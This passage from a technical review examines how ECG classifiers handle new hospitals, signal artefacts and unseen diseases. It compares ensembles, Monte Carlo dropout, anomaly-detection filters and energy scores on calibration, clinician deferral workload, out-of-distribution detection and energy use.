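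When the team restricted PTB-XL's "normal" class to recordings with the original normal label, the ensemble's F1 score rose from 0.559 to 0.699. Its apparent drop from its CPSC score shrank by nearly half, from 0.297 to 0.157. Better labels may not explain all of that gain, because removing recordings also changes how common each diagnosis is. Still, no uncertainty estimate could have detected this problem, or any other difference in labelling rules.

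The remaining loss may also have more than one cause. About half of the external recordings had at least one diagnosis outside the model's nine classes, often alongside one of the nine. Performance appears to have fallen most for ST depression and ST elevation, although one sentence in the study says the model recognised them accurately.

Adding training data from a second hospital improved F1 scores only slightly at a third. Adding PTB-XL to the training data raised the F1 score on G12EC from 0.736 to 0.741, and adding G12EC raised the score on the PTB-XL subset from 0.699 to 0.728. F1 was above 0.80 in every combination where the training data included recordings from the test hospital's dataset.

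### Filtering, voltage scale and home recordings

The effect of signal processing is easier to isolate, because researchers can run the same recordings through a model before and after filtering. Nolin-Lapalme, Sowa and colleagues (2026) did this in *Foundation models for electrocardiogram interpretation* with their DeepECG models, which were trained on over a million ECGs from the Montreal Heart Institute and recognise 77 conditions. Their software removes slow drift if a recording has at least ten times as much energy below 1 Hz as between 1 and 30 Hz. It then flattens narrow peaks in the frequency spectrum, such as mains hum, and rescales the voltages to match the Montreal recordings.

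Together these steps raised the AUROC from 0.828 to 0.995 on a Canadian study of ageing and from 0.813 to 0.988 on the UK Biobank. They made little difference on two datasets whose frequency content already resembled that of the training data. If these figures hold up, much of what looks like a change of population may come from differences in recording equipment and file format, which a hospital can correct without new labels.

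The largest gain, from 0.741 to 0.992, was on the Montreal dataset that Nolin-Lapalme and colleagues used for training, although they describe the drop to 0.74 as what can happen when a model is used at a new site where recordings contain artefacts. It is also unclear how much of the gain came from filtering and how much from correcting the units. They write in their methods section that the Montreal recordings only needed conversion to millivolts, but in their limitations they mention wave artefacts of unknown origin in the same recordings.

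Their AUROC also pools all 77 conditions, which makes high values easier to reach. If one condition occurs in 90% of recordings and another in 1%, a program that ignored the ECG and always gave them probabilities of 0.90 and 0.01 would score 0.5 on each condition separately but about 0.95 on the pooled measure. Results for particular groups of conditions vary more. For the model trained directly on labelled ECGs, the AUROC for heart attack and poor blood supply was 0.984 in Montreal, 0.954 at seven other hospitals and 0.867 on four public datasets. Differences in labelling may explain some of this variation, because one language model assigned the labels at all seven hospitals, while most labels in the public datasets were assigned in other ways.

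None of these figures shows whether the models became less certain when the signal was wrong. An error in voltage scale would affect every member of an ensemble, even those trained on different frequency bands, because it multiplies all frequencies by the same factor. The members could then all give the same wrong answer.

A change of device can raise uncertainty, however. *From clinic to couch* varied the shares of clinic, home and long-term ECGs in a model's training data. A larger share of home recordings raised accuracy from 91.7% to 94.8% on 1,000 home-monitoring ECGs, half sinus rhythm and half atrial fibrillation, which cut errors from 83 to 52. Uncertainty from Monte Carlo dropout was consistently higher for types of recording that were rare in training. The paper doesn't give figures for this increase or show whether uncertainty was higher for the 83 misread ECGs than for the others.

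### Calibration and error ranking at a new hospital

Barandas and colleagues measured calibration on CPSC, on G12EC and on the PTB-XL subset with matching "normal" labels. The table shows the ECE, for which lower is better.

| Method | CPSC | G12EC | PTB-XL subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.047 | 0.121 | 0.115 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.048 | 0.120 | 0.115 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.057 | 0.043 | 0.040 |
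| Plain ensemble | 0.026 | 0.034 | 0.045 |
| Bootstrap ensemble | 0.045 | 0.048 | 0.062 |

The single network's calibration error more than doubled at the new hospitals, while the plain ensemble's stayed below 0.05. This is the clearest benefit of an ensemble in the study, since it improved accuracy very little. Monte Carlo dropout, with only one trained network, was as well calibrated as the ensemble outside CPSC, and better calibrated there than on CPSC. Dropout may have made the model underconfident on CPSC, so that its confidence happened to fit the lower accuracy elsewhere.

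Errors for individual diseases may also be larger than the ECE of 0.034 suggests. Most of the nine diagnoses are absent from most recordings. If the calculation pools all the yes-or-no answers, the many easy "no" answers will keep the ECE low even when the probabilities for a rare disease are far off.

Despite good calibration on average, the plain ensemble's uncertainty separated wrong answers from right ones less well on G12EC and PTB-XL than on CPSC. Barandas and colleagues report this separation as the difference between the average uncertainty of wrong and right answers, divided by the typical spread of the values. For total uncertainty, it fell from 1.34 on CPSC to 0.98 on G12EC and 0.76 on PTB-XL. If the uncertainties of both groups followed normal curves with the same spread, the fall from 1.34 to 0.76 would lower the AUROC for finding errors from about 0.83 to 0.70. The real spreads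 differed, so this conversion is rough.

From CPSC to the other two datasets, the gap shrank somewhat less for measures of disagreement between members than for total uncertainty. The gap for the variance of the members' probabilities was smaller than that for total uncertainty on CPSC (1.25) but larger on G12EC (1.06) and PTB-XL (0.88). The gap for mutual information, the epistemic score that Wiedeman and Wang used, fell from 1.02 on CPSC to 0.91 on G12EC and 0.74 on PTB-XL, and was never larger than that for total uncertainty. A hospital that chose its uncertainty score by testing on its own patients could therefore pick one that works less well on patients from elsewhere.

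### Clinician workload with a fixed deferral threshold

A hospital that buys a model may also use the deferral threshold that comes with it. Barandas and colleagues set a threshold on the variance of the members' probabilities so that the plain ensemble would defer 15% of the training recordings. The same threshold deferred 20.7% of the CPSC test recordings, 38.5% of those from G12EC and 31.7% of the PTB-XL subset.

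The table converts their results into counts per 1,000 recordings. The counts of right and wrong answers are calculated from their reported uncertainty sensitivity and precision, where precision is the share of deferred answers that were wrong. An answer seems to count as wrong if any of its nine labels is wrong.

| Per 1,000 recordings | CPSC | G12EC | PTB-XL subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred | 207 | 385 | 317 |
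| Deferred, model wrong | 113 | 229 | 214 |
| Deferred, model right | 94 | 156 | 103 |
| Not deferred | 793 | 615 | 683 |
| Not deferred, model wrong | 84 | 118 | 172 |
| Error rate among those not deferred | 11% | 19% | 25% |

If a hospital records 1,000 ECGs a day and a clinician needs two minutes to read each one, a hospital that plans for 150 deferrals would set aside five hours for reading. At the G12EC deferral rate, the reading would take almost 13 hours, and the unchecked answers would still contain nearly twice as many errors per recording as on CPSC. Deferral raised the F1 score on G12EC from 0.736 to 0.844, slightly below the ensemble's score on CPSC without deferral.

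Some of the extra work arose because the team set the threshold on the training recordings. The ensemble had already fitted these, so its uncertainty was lower on them than on new recordings from the same source. That alone raised the deferral rate from 15% to 20.7%, even before the change of hospital. A threshold set on held-out CPSC recordings would have predicted the workload more accurately, although the deferral rate on G12EC would still have been well above the prediction.

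A small change in uncertainty can cause such an increase. As a rough illustration, suppose that uncertainty follows a normal curve. A threshold that 15% of recordings exceed lies 1.04 standard deviations above the average. If the average rises by 0.74 standard deviations, 38.5% will exceed it. For a higher threshold that 5% of recordings exceed, the same rise would increase the share to 18%, so a hospital that plans to defer fewer cases can face a larger proportional increase.

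The hospital could instead fix the number of deferrals at what its staff can handle. This limits the clinicians' workload but leaves more errors in the remaining answers. On G12EC, about 347 of every 1,000 answers were wrong. Even if the hospital deferred the 150 most uncertain answers and all of them were wrong, 197 errors would remain among the other 850, an error rate of 23%.

A jump in the deferral rate can be a warning that new recordings differ from the training data, and measuring it requires no labels. Barandas and colleagues interpret their own high rates as a sign that the model needs retraining. But the rate does not show how serious the problem is. The ensemble made more errors on the PTB-XL subset than on G12EC, yet deferred fewer recordings.

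A hospital can also choose a new threshold from unlabelled local recordings if it only wants to defer a certain share of them. Counting the errors that remain requires labels, so clinicians have to read a random sample of the recordings that the model did not defer. They would need to read about 400 to estimate an error rate of about 20% to within 4 percentage points. Conformal prediction needs labelled local recordings for the same reason.

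### Unseen diseases from another hospital

Barandas and colleagues also tested whether uncertainty rises for diseases the model never learned. They took 2,214 PTB-XL recordings with signs of a heart attack and 1,553 with hypertrophy (thickened heart muscle) or enlarged chambers. These conditions are not among the model's nine classes, and the team removed recordings that also showed any of those nine. The table gives the AUROC for using uncertainty to distinguish these recordings from the CPSC test set.

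| Method and score | Heart attack | Hypertrophy |
|---|---|---|
| Single network, entropy | 0.767 | 0.703 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, total | 0.767 | 0.717 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, epistemic | 0.450 | 0.529 |
| Plain ensemble, total | 0.794 | 0.764 |
| Plain ensemble, epistemic | 0.751 | 0.787 |
| Plain ensemble, variance | 0.778 | 0.790 |
| Bootstrap ensemble, total | 0.791 | 0.767 |
| Bootstrap ensemble, epistemic | 0.764 | 0.794 |
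| Bootstrap ensemble, variance | 0.783 | 0.793 |

The ensembles did best, but they were only modestly better than a single network on heart attacks. Dropout's epistemic score was worse than chance there, meaning its predictions tended to vary less between passes for an unseen heart attack than for a familiar CPSC recording. Several methods designed to detect unfamiliar inputs did worse than plain entropy on heart attacks.

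With the 15% threshold, the ensemble deferred 63.4% of the heart-attack recordings and 66.6% of those with hypertrophy. It would therefore have given a wrong answer to about a third of patients with a disease absent from its training data.

Even these results may overstate the method's ability to detect new diseases, because the unseen diseases came from PTB-XL and the familiar recordings from CPSC. A detector could succeed partly by detecting the change of hospital. The ensemble deferred 43 to 46 percentage points more of the unseen diseases than of the familiar CPSC recordings, but only 32 to 35 points more than of the familiar recordings in the PTB-XL subset. By this estimate, the change of hospital accounts for about a quarter of the apparent ability to detect new diseases. A fairer AUROC would compare unseen and familiar diseases within PTB-XL.

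The bootstrap ensemble is the study's nearest equivalent to a diversified ensemble, since its members differ in their training data as well as their starting weights. It was within about 0.01 of the plain ensemble on all three scores in the table for detecting unseen diseases. Its calibration was worse on all three datasets, and its F1 score was slightly lower. A likely reason is that resampling with replacement leaves out about 37% of the distinct recordings, so each member was trained on roughly 3,500 of the 5,500 available.

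This result counts against the idea that any added difference between members improves uncertainty, but it is weak evidence about Wiedeman and Wang's methods. Networks trained on overlapping samples from one hospital can still learn the same features, and decorrelation penalises them for doing so. Differences of 0.01 could also be chance. When Wang and Lu re-split their German data into training and test patients ten times, the average AUROC on their Chinese data had a standard deviation of 0.023. The standard deviation was 0.006 when they changed only the starting weights.

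### Adapting to local recordings

To test deferred recordings as new training data, Barandas and colleagues retrained the ensemble on external recordings, adding the 400 most uncertain at each step. After about 2,000 had been added, performance on external recordings approached its level on CPSC. Choosing by uncertainty worked better than choosing at random, and performance on CPSC did not fall. At the G12EC deferral rate, a hospital would collect 2,000 deferred recordings from about 5,200 ECGs.

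Another approach is to measure how unusual the new data are and adapt the model accordingly. The ADAPTOOD method of Vavaroutas and colleagues starts from a network trained to detect atrial fibrillation and retrains part of it on 1,000 or fewer local recordings. What the method calls uncertainty is a distance between two datasets, so it cannot tell a clinician which patient to check. It reduces each recording to a single number, calculates two standard distances between the old and new data, d_H (Hellinger) and d_M (Mahalanobis), and combines them as

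D = ½(d_H / 10) + ½(d_M / 10).

The number of layers to retrain, out of L, is then

L × [(1 − D) + e^(−αD)] / 2,

where α is a positive constant. If the two datasets are identical, D is 0 and the method retrains every layer. The more they differ, the fewer layers it retrains. This is hard to square with the stated motivation, which is that existing methods adapt too much to mild shifts and too little to severe ones. The Hellinger distance also has little influence, because it never exceeds 1 in its usual definition and so adds at most 0.05 to D.

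ADAPTOOD was still the most accurate method on all five test datasets, beating the best alternative by 1.3 to 6.0 percentage points. Without its automatic search for good training settings, its lead was 0.5 to 3.1 points. No reported variant replaces the distance-based rule with a fixed number of layers, so the experiments do not show whether measuring the shift helped.

It is also uncertain whether such distances predict failure. Barandas and colleagues found a strong relation across diagnoses. Wang and Lu trained the same network five times and found that its results in China were not significantly correlated with the distance between its German and Chinese features (r = 0.37, p = 0.54). Five runs are too few to rule out a relation.

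Wang and Lu's main experiment measured how many local labels a transferred model needs. They trained a small network on 38 features calculated from German ECGs, such as heart rate and wave heights, and tested it on Chinese ECGs. Only four of the 13 classes had enough Chinese cases to evaluate. The last column gives the AUROC after they refitted the network's final step on 1,596 labelled Chinese recordings.

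| Diagnosis | Germany | China, unadapted | China, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left ventricular hypertrophy | 0.919 | 0.920 | 0.924 |
| Normal | 0.868 | 0.819 | 0.954 |
| Inverted T waves | 0.811 | 0.665 | 0.730 |
| ST depression | 0.836 | 0.614 | 0.707 |
| Average | 0.859 | 0.754 | 0.829 |

Performance on hypertrophy transferred without loss, but performance on ST depression fell much of the way towards chance. A hospital that knew only the average performance could not tell which diagnoses to trust. Oddly, the adapted model did better on "normal" in China than the original had in Germany. The labels may again be responsible. Fast rhythms did not count as normal and the Chinese sample had a high average heart rate, so the refitted model could have learned to separate many recordings by heart rate alone.

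With only 159 labelled recordings, the average already reached 0.795. At that size, refitting only the final step gave much better calibration than retraining the whole network, with an ECE of 0.035 against 0.132. With 1,596 labelled recordings, retraining the whole network gave the better AUROC (0.850 against 0.829) but still the worse ECE (0.030 against 0.017). Wang and Lu do not report calibration before adaptation, so their study does not show how overconfident the German model initially was on Chinese patients.

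They also combined seven diagnoses into one score for deciding which ECGs a cardiologist should see first, and calibrated it on separate Chinese recordings. Its ECE on the test recordings was low, at 0.018, but 90 of the 93 positive cases had hypertrophy, and performance varied between groups of patients. The AUROC was 0.863 at ages 50 to 64 but 0.708 from age 65. The calibration slope, which is 1 when differences between predicted risks have the right size, was 0.97 for men and 0.44 for women. With a slope of 0.44, a woman whose predicted odds are ten times another's has real odds only about 2.8 times as high. The women included only 31 positive cases, so the exact slope is uncertain, but chance would not readily explain the difference between the sexes (p = 0.015).

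## Tests with unseen diseases and unreadable signals

Labelled local recordings can adapt a model to a new hospital, but they do not help with a disease that is not one of the model's output classes. Recordings of such diseases and unreadable signals are both out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. The model should defer them, so researchers test whether some score is higher for OOD inputs than for familiar recordings.

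### How to build an OOD test

Researchers cannot collect recordings of every disease that a model might be given, so they simulate an unseen disease by removing a known one from the training data. They then test the trained model on recordings with and without that disease. The AUROC again measures how well the score separates the two groups.

Ibrahim, Meijer and colleagues (2025) built four such tests from PTB-XL in *Enhancing ECG Classification Robustness with Lightweight Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Filters*, and Ibrahim and colleagues reused them in their 2026 study of low-energy monitoring. PTB-XL sorts its diagnoses into five groups: normal, heart attack, conduction disturbance (such as a bundle branch block), ST/T change and hypertrophy. Each test withholds one of the four disease groups. An ECG showing only hypertrophy is therefore OOD in one test and familiar in the other three,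 although the signal is the same.

In their tests on brain signals, Mulder, Valdenegro-Toro and colleagues (*The Challenge of Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Motor Imagery BCIs*, 2026) also count an input as out-of-distribution (OOD) if its class is outside the label set, because it is much harder to say when an unusual example of a known class becomes OOD.

Patients with several diagnoses complicate the definition of out-of-distribution (OOD). Suppose the test withholds heart attacks from training, and a patient has both a heart attack and a conduction disturbance. The classifier can correctly report the conduction disturbance, but the test still counts the recording as OOD. This is reasonable for a hospital, because the report would omit the heart attack. The team had to remove every training recording with the withheld label, including those that also showed a familiar disease.

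For unreadable signals, the team used the Brno University of Technology ECG Quality Database (BUT QDB), which has 18 long single-lead recordings from people going about their day. Experts divided the signal into three quality classes. In the worst class, even the QRS complexes are undetectable. A ten-second window counted as unreadable if at least one second of it was in this class. The team trained the detectors only on better signals from other patients.

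### Scores from the classifier

A classifier's own uncertainty, such as the entropy of its probabilities or the disagreement among ensemble members, can serve as an OOD score. An early large study, *Uncertainty estimation for deep learning-based automated analysis of 12-lead electrocardiograms*, compared six methods on 526,656 ECGs from three datasets, looking at how well they ranked cases, their calibration and their robustness to OOD data. Methods that modelled both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, including a Bayesian network and an ensemble with an extra output, did best.

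According to Ibrahim and colleagues, the network in *Meeting the unmet needs of clinicians from AI systems* (Elul, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2021) has a separate yes-or-no output for each known heart rhythm, and classifies a rhythm as unknown if every output is "no". Softmax does not allow a network to reject every known rhythm. The rule fails if an unknown rhythm looks enough like a known one to produce a "yes". The network also uses Monte Carlo dropout to estimate uncertainty, and the system flags patients for whom its outputs are unusable.

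The energy score uses information that softmax discards. If s₁ to sₖ are the class scores before softmax, the energy is

E = −ln(e^s₁ + … + e^sₖ).

Lower energy is meant to indicate a more familiar input. Suppose one ECG gets the scores 8, 2 and 1, and another gets 3, −3 and −4. The differences between scores are the same, so softmax gives the leading class a probability of 0.997 in both cases. But the energies are −8.0 and −3.0, because the second ECG has a lower score for every class.

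Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy diagnosis of Electrocardiography signals based on out-of-distribution detection*, combined this score with ReAct, which caps each feature in the layer before the class scores. The cap stops a few extreme features from making an unfamiliar beat look familiar. They tested the combination on short ECG segments from the MIT-BIH Arrhythmia and INCART databases, with training and test data from different patients.

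| Withheld beat types | Unseen test beats | AUROC, softmax | AUROC, energy with ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atrial premature and right bundle branch block (MIT-BIH) | 1,331 | 0.70 | 0.97 |
| Premature ventricular and left bundle branch block (MIT-BIH) | 2,457 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Atrial premature (INCART) | 290 | 0.14 | 0.70 |

The study numbers its tasks inconsistently, so the table matches results to beat types by the number of unseen beats. The unseen beats in the top row are nearly all bundle branch block, and those in the middle row are all premature ventricular beats, because the test patients had no left bundle branch block. The test set has only ten patients, so the 0.97 may depend on one or two people's heartbeats.

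On INCART, softmax did far worse than chance because it was usually more confident about the unseen beats than the familiar ones. An atrial premature beat often has an ordinary QRS complex and stands out mainly because it comes early. The reported 260-millisecond segments are too short to show that timing. Yu and colleagues also report an area under the precision-recall curve of 99.75% for their method on this task. That figure seems to be for detecting familiar beats, which make up 99.4% of the test, so random scores would reach about 99.4%.

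Another weakness is that the team chose the ReAct cap using a test set that contained the unseen beats, which a hospital could not do for a disease it had not yet encountered. They also report that ReAct raised the AUROC for premature ventricular beats from 0.54 with energy alone to 0.85. The 0.54 cannot be right, because their reported detection error of 21.2% for energy alone implies an AUROC of at least 0.577. The detection error with ReAct was also about 21.2%, so the real benefit was probably much smaller.

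### Detectors trained on familiar recordings

A separate detector learns to recognize familiar recordings without learning to diagnose them. Its training data include every disease the classifier was trained to recognize, so it should accept recordings of all these diseases as familiar.

Several designs are in use:

- An autoencoder compresses a recording to a few numbers and reconstructs it from them. The score is the reconstruction error.
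- Masked anomaly detection hides a small part of the recording and predicts it from the rest. The score adds up the errors as each part is hidden in turn.
- A normalizing flow transforms recordings step by step into a simple distribution, which allows it to calculate how probable each recording is. Improbable recordings get high scores.
- A diffusion model partly covers the recording in random noise and then removes the noise. The score is again the reconstruction error.

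Deep support vector data description (Deep SVDD) reconstructs nothing. It trains a network to place familiar recordings close together, then measures how far away a new one falls:

1. A network φ turns each recording x into a list of numbers φ(x), for example 128 of them. These are the coordinates of a point.
2. Before training, the engineer runs familiar recordings through the network and fixes a centre c, usually the average of their points.
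3. Training adjusts the network's weights to make the average squared distance ‖φ(x) − c‖² as small as possible over the familiar recordings. It needs no examples of unfamiliar ones.
4. A new recording gets the score s(x) = ‖φ(x) − c‖².
5. The system rejects the recording if its score exceeds a chosen threshold.

Suppose the network produces only two numbers and the centre is (1, 2). A recording at (1.1, 1.8) has a score of 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05, and one at (2.5, 0.5) has a score of 1.5² + 1.5² = 4.5. With a threshold of 1, the system would pass on only the first recording for diagnosis.

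Deep SVDD works only if the features that bring familiar recordings together leave unfamiliar ones far from the centre, c. Training does not directly ensure this. A network that mapped every input to c would have a training loss of zero and detect nothing.

### Unseen diseases are harder to detect than unreadable signals

In 2025, Ibrahim and colleagues tried 100 network designs for each of six detectors, limiting each design to 512,000 weights so that it would fit on a small device. The 2026 study repeated the comparison without the diffusion model, which had done worst and needed too much memory, and added Monte Carlo dropout and plain ensembles. The table gives the best AUROC for each method in the 2026 study, averaged over five training runs. Dropout and the ensemble use epistemic uncertainty as their score.

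| Method | Hypertrophy | Conduction disturbance | ST/T change | Heart attack | Unreadable signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep SVDD | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.99 |
| Masked anomaly detection | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.97 |
| Normalizing flow | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.98 |
| Autoencoder | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.71 | – |
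| Plain ensemble | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.69 | – |

Every detector found unreadable signals easily but had difficulty detecting unseen diseases. A window without detectable QRS complexes looks unlike any readable ECG, whereas the ECG of a patient with an unseen disease still has P waves, QRS complexes and T waves that mostly resemble familiar ones. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that this comparison does not prove noise is inherently easier to detect, because the two tasks used different datasets, numbers of leads and signal processing. The dashes are there because a classifier needs at least two classes, and only readable signal was left in the training data for the noise task.

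Suppose the scores of familiar and OOD recordings follow normal distributions with the same spread, and the hospital accepts false alarms on 15% of familiar recordings. A detector with an AUROC of 0.99 would then flag about 99% of OOD recordings, compared with 58% at an AUROC of 0.81 and 38% at 0.70. If 20 of 1,000 patients had the unseen disease, the detector with an AUROC of 0.70 would flag about 8 of them and raise 147 false alarms.

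The plain ensemble had an AUROC of 0.69 for both hypertrophy and heart attack. Barandas and colleagues found higher values, 0.79 and 0.75, when the unseen diseases came from a different hospital. The studies differ in other ways too, but the lower figures are consistent with the suspicion that some of the earlier success came from detecting the change of hospital.

Signs of a disease can remain in the training data after its label is withheld. Hypertrophy and conduction disturbances can also change the ST segment and the T wave, so a detector trained on them learns to treat such changes as familiar. In 2025, Ibrahim and colleagues used this to explain why ST/T changes and heart attacks were the hardest diseases to detect. They were more cautious in their 2026 study because they had not checked which features the remaining training data contained. The overlap cannot be the whole explanation,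 since ST/T change was the easiest of the four diseases to detect with dropout and the ensemble. Some ensemble members may have classified the unfamiliar ST/T changes as hypertrophy while others did not, which would have increased their disagreement.

The autoencoder may miss a disease because it reconstructs the unfamiliar waveform well, which keeps the error small. A normalizing flow can also miss a disease if it assigns a high probability to any signal whose neighbouring values fit together plausibly, even when the heartbeat as a whole is abnormal. The diffusion model had an AUROC of just 0.52 for heart attacks. Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that its random noise barely covered the slow parts of the ECG, so abnormalities remained after reconstruction.

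No method was best on every disease, and the ranking changed between 2025 and 2026. Deep SVDD led in three of the four disease tests in 2025, but only in conduction disturbance in 2026. Averaged over the four diseases, the 2026 AUROCs were 0.73 for masked anomaly detection, 0.72 for Deep SVDD, 0.71 for the normalizing flow and for dropout, and 0.70 for the ensemble. All methods received ten-second recordings reduced to 512 measurements, or about 51 a second. This reduction removes everything above 26 Hz, which may include some of the fine detail in the QRS complex.

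### A filter in front of the classifier

In their other 2026 experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether rejecting recordings improves a whole monitoring system. They placed a Deep SVDD filter in front of a classifier that had learned the four remaining diagnostic groups. The filter rejected recordings with high scores, and the classifier classified the rest. They also tested two alternatives to the filter, dropout and a plain ensemble, each of which rejected the recordings on which its own predictions disagreed most.

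The test data combined unseen diseases with noise. The team added electrode motion noise from the MIT-BIH Noise Stress Test Database to about 16.5% of the PTB-XL recordings, including recordings of both familiar and unseen diseases. They took that share from BUT QDB and estimated realistic noise levels from its unreadable parts. The noise lasted between one and ten seconds and started at a random time.

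A decision counted as correct if the system rejected a recording with an unseen disease or added noise, or if it accepted a clean, familiar recording and got all four labels right. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions, with the percentage of recordings rejected in brackets. Each method used the threshold that maximized its percentage of correct decisions.

| Withheld disease | Filter and classifier | Monte Carlo dropout | Plain ensemble |
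|---|---|---|---|
| Hypertrophy | 65.0 (22.0) | 60.1 (28.5) | 63.0 (26.5) |
| Conduction disturbance | 65.1 (28.0) | 60.9 (35.0) | 63.3 (37.0) |
| ST/T change | 61.6 (29.5) | 62.8 (42.5) | 62.4 (41.5) |
| Heart attack | 62.6 (35.0) | 62.5 (47.5) | 61.6 (40.0) |

The filter raised the share of correct decisions by 15.0 to 19.4 percentage points over the same classifier without rejection. In the 2025 version of the experiment, the largest gain was 21.0 points. The filter outperformed the ensemble by at most 2 points and did slightly worse than the ensemble for ST/T change.

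Much of the gain over no rejection may come from rejecting noisy recordings. Without rejection, every noisy recording counts as a wrong decision, even if the classifier labels it correctly. A filter that rejected exactly the noisy 16.5% of recordings and missed every unseen disease would gain 16.5 points, about as much as the actual filter did. The published gain combines both kinds of rejection, so it is not strong evidence that the filter detects unseen diseases.

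The scoring rule also treats every noisy recording as one that should be rejected. A ten-second ECG with one second of electrode motion can still have nine readable seconds, and a good classifier might recognise the disease from those. Such a recording is corrupted but not OOD, and rejecting it wastes a clinician's time. Yet the rule scores a filter that rejects recordings with any noise higher than one that rejects only unreadable recordings.

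The choice of settings makes the results optimistic for all three methods. Ibrahim and colleagues chose the rejection thresholds that worked best on the test data, and they acknowledge that a deployed system could not do this without labels. They also used test results to choose a different Deep SVDD network for each withheld disease, with 15,360 weights for heart attacks and 140,672 for ST/T changes. A hospital could not do this because it would not know in advance which unfamiliar disease would appear. The small differences in the table might not appear in a test on new patients, because the five training runs all used the same recordings.

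A rejected recording leaves the patient without a diagnosis. A wearable device that records continuously in ten-second windows produces 8,640 windows a day, and at the filter's rejection rates, between about 1,900 and 3,000 of them would be rejected. No clinician could read that many for each patient. The device would have to repeat the recording, wait for a better signal or send the clinician only some of the rejected windows, and the study did not test any of these options.

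### The energy cost of each method

A filter runs before the classifier, while dropout and ensembles must run the classifier several times before they have a score. Let E_f be the energy of the filter, E_c that of one classifier run, r the share of recordings rejected and K the number of runs. The average energy per recording is then

- E_f + (1 − r)E_c with a filter;
- K × E_c with dropout or an ensemble.

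One run of the smaller of the two classifiers used about 1.75 millijoules (mJ) on a small device's processor. With hypertrophy withheld, the filter used about 5.6 mJ per recording and rejected 22% of recordings. The classifier ran only on the other 78%, so the system used an average of 7.0 mJ per recording (5.6 + 0.78 × 1.75). Dropout ran the classifier 30 times and used 52.5 mJ, and an ensemble of ten used 17.5 mJ. Across the four tests, the filter system used 1.9 to 7.0 mJ and the ensembles used 8.8 to 17.5 mJ.

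Over a day of continuous monitoring, dropout would use 454 joules and the filter system 17 to 60. For comparison, a complete wireless ECG patch that Ibrahim and colleagues cite runs on 1 milliwatt, or 86 joules a day. With the larger classifier, dropout needed 41 to 61 seconds to process each ten-second recording, so it could not have kept up with the incoming signal. The gap in energy use narrows on a chip with a special unit for neural networks. There, dropout used 33 joules a day with the smaller classifier, while the ensembles used 6 to 11 and the filter system used 2 to 8.

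The filter saves no energy compared with a classifier that rejects nothing, which would use 1.75 mJ per recording, a quarter of what the filter system used with hypertrophy withheld. Computing an ordinary network's entropy or energy score would take hardly more energy than running the classifier once, but the study included neither score. De Jong and colleagues recommend a single network as a baseline, and in tests by Barandas and colleagues, a single network's entropy detected unseen heart attacks almost as well as an ensemble did.

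Ibrahim and Meijer work for NXP Semiconductors, which makes the microcontroller used for the energy measurements. All the methods ran on the same board, so this does not obviously favour any of them, but the company has an interest in methods that fit on its small chips. The measurements cover only the neural networks, not the sensor or radio, so they do not show how long a battery would last.

### Doubt between known labels and unfamiliarity

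One argument against using classifier uncertainty for this task is that it measures doubt about which known label fits, whereas an OOD score should measure whether the recording resembles the training data. A classifier can be uncertain about an ECG on the border between normal and ST/T change even when its training data included similar recordings. If heart attacks were left out of training, every ensemble member may confidently give the same wrong label to one that closely resembles a conduction disturbance.

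Mulder and colleagues trained networks to recognise from brain signals which movement a person was imagining, then tested them on a movement left out of training. For many participants, uncertainty was higher for the familiar movements than for the unseen one, because the familiar ones were hard to tell apart. In ECG classification, this problem should be greatest for diagnoses on which the classifier is often unsure.

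Still, Monte Carlo dropout did best of the seven techniques they compared, which included measures of distance and density in the network's features. Networks that classified the familiar movements more accurately were also better at detecting the unseen one. Uncertainty between known labels is a poor guide when the classifier is weak, but a more accurate classifier assigns less uncertainty to familiar inputs, which makes unfamiliar ones easier to detect.

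In the PTB-XL tests, detectors that ignore the diagnosis did better on hypertrophy and conduction disturbance, while dropout did better on ST/T change and heart attack. A detector separate from the classifier measures similarity in features that may have little to do with disease, so it can miss a small change that matters for diagnosis. The energy score avoids part of this problem because it uses the classifier's class scores but does not depend only on the differences between them.

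Another reply is that hospitals care about wrong answers, and a classifier can still be right about an unfamiliar recording. Wong, Christensen and colleagues (2025) tested this on fetal ultrasound images in *Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection*. Their main classifier identified which of four body parts an image showed. They also trained networks on the same images to predict the scanner model, the image type or the mother's body mass index group, and used eight methods to calculate uncertainty from each of these networks.

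The best network for detecting unfamiliar images depended on what had changed. With almost every method, uncertainty about the scanner model worked best for images from another hospital or from less advanced scanners. Uncertainty about the body part was by far the best for images of other body parts from the original hospital. For images of other body parts from another hospital, uncertainty about the scanner model worked slightly better, perhaps because some of those images came from different equipment.

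Wong and colleagues then used each score to decide when the body-part classifier should withhold its answer. On images from other hospitals and scanners, the remaining answers were generally more accurate when this decision was based on the classifier's own uncertainty than on uncertainty about the scanner, even though uncertainty about the scanner was better at detecting that the images were unfamiliar. They conclude that a hospital should judge a score by OOD detection if it wants to know when its data have changed, and by the accuracy of the remaining answers if it wants to refer doubtful cases to clinicians.

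This reply is much weaker for unseen diseases. The deferral test covered only images of the four familiar body parts, which the classifier could label correctly. It cannot give a complete answer for a recording of an unseen disease, so every such recording that the system fails to flag leads to an error, however confident the classifier is.

A hospital could defer a recording if either the classifier's uncertainty or a separate detector's score is high. The two approaches missed different diseases in the PTB-XL tests, so together they might catch more, but with more false alarms. Ibrahim and colleagues did not test this combination, because their classifier accepted every recording that passed the filter. Diversified ensembles might reduce the need for a separate detector, but only if their members disagree more about an unseen disease than the members of a plain ensemble do.

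## Do diversified members fail on different recordings?

Diversifying an ensemble can only help with noise, new hospitals or unseen diseases if its members stop making the same mistakes there. The argument that they will stop rests on three claims:

1. The members of a plain ensemble err together in noise and at new hospitals because they rely on the same features, as they do under attack.
2. Decorrelation and Fourier partitioning reduce this sharing.
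3. The reduction persists on recordings unlike the training data.

Whether the resulting disagreement points to the errors is a separate matter.

### Shared errors without an attacker

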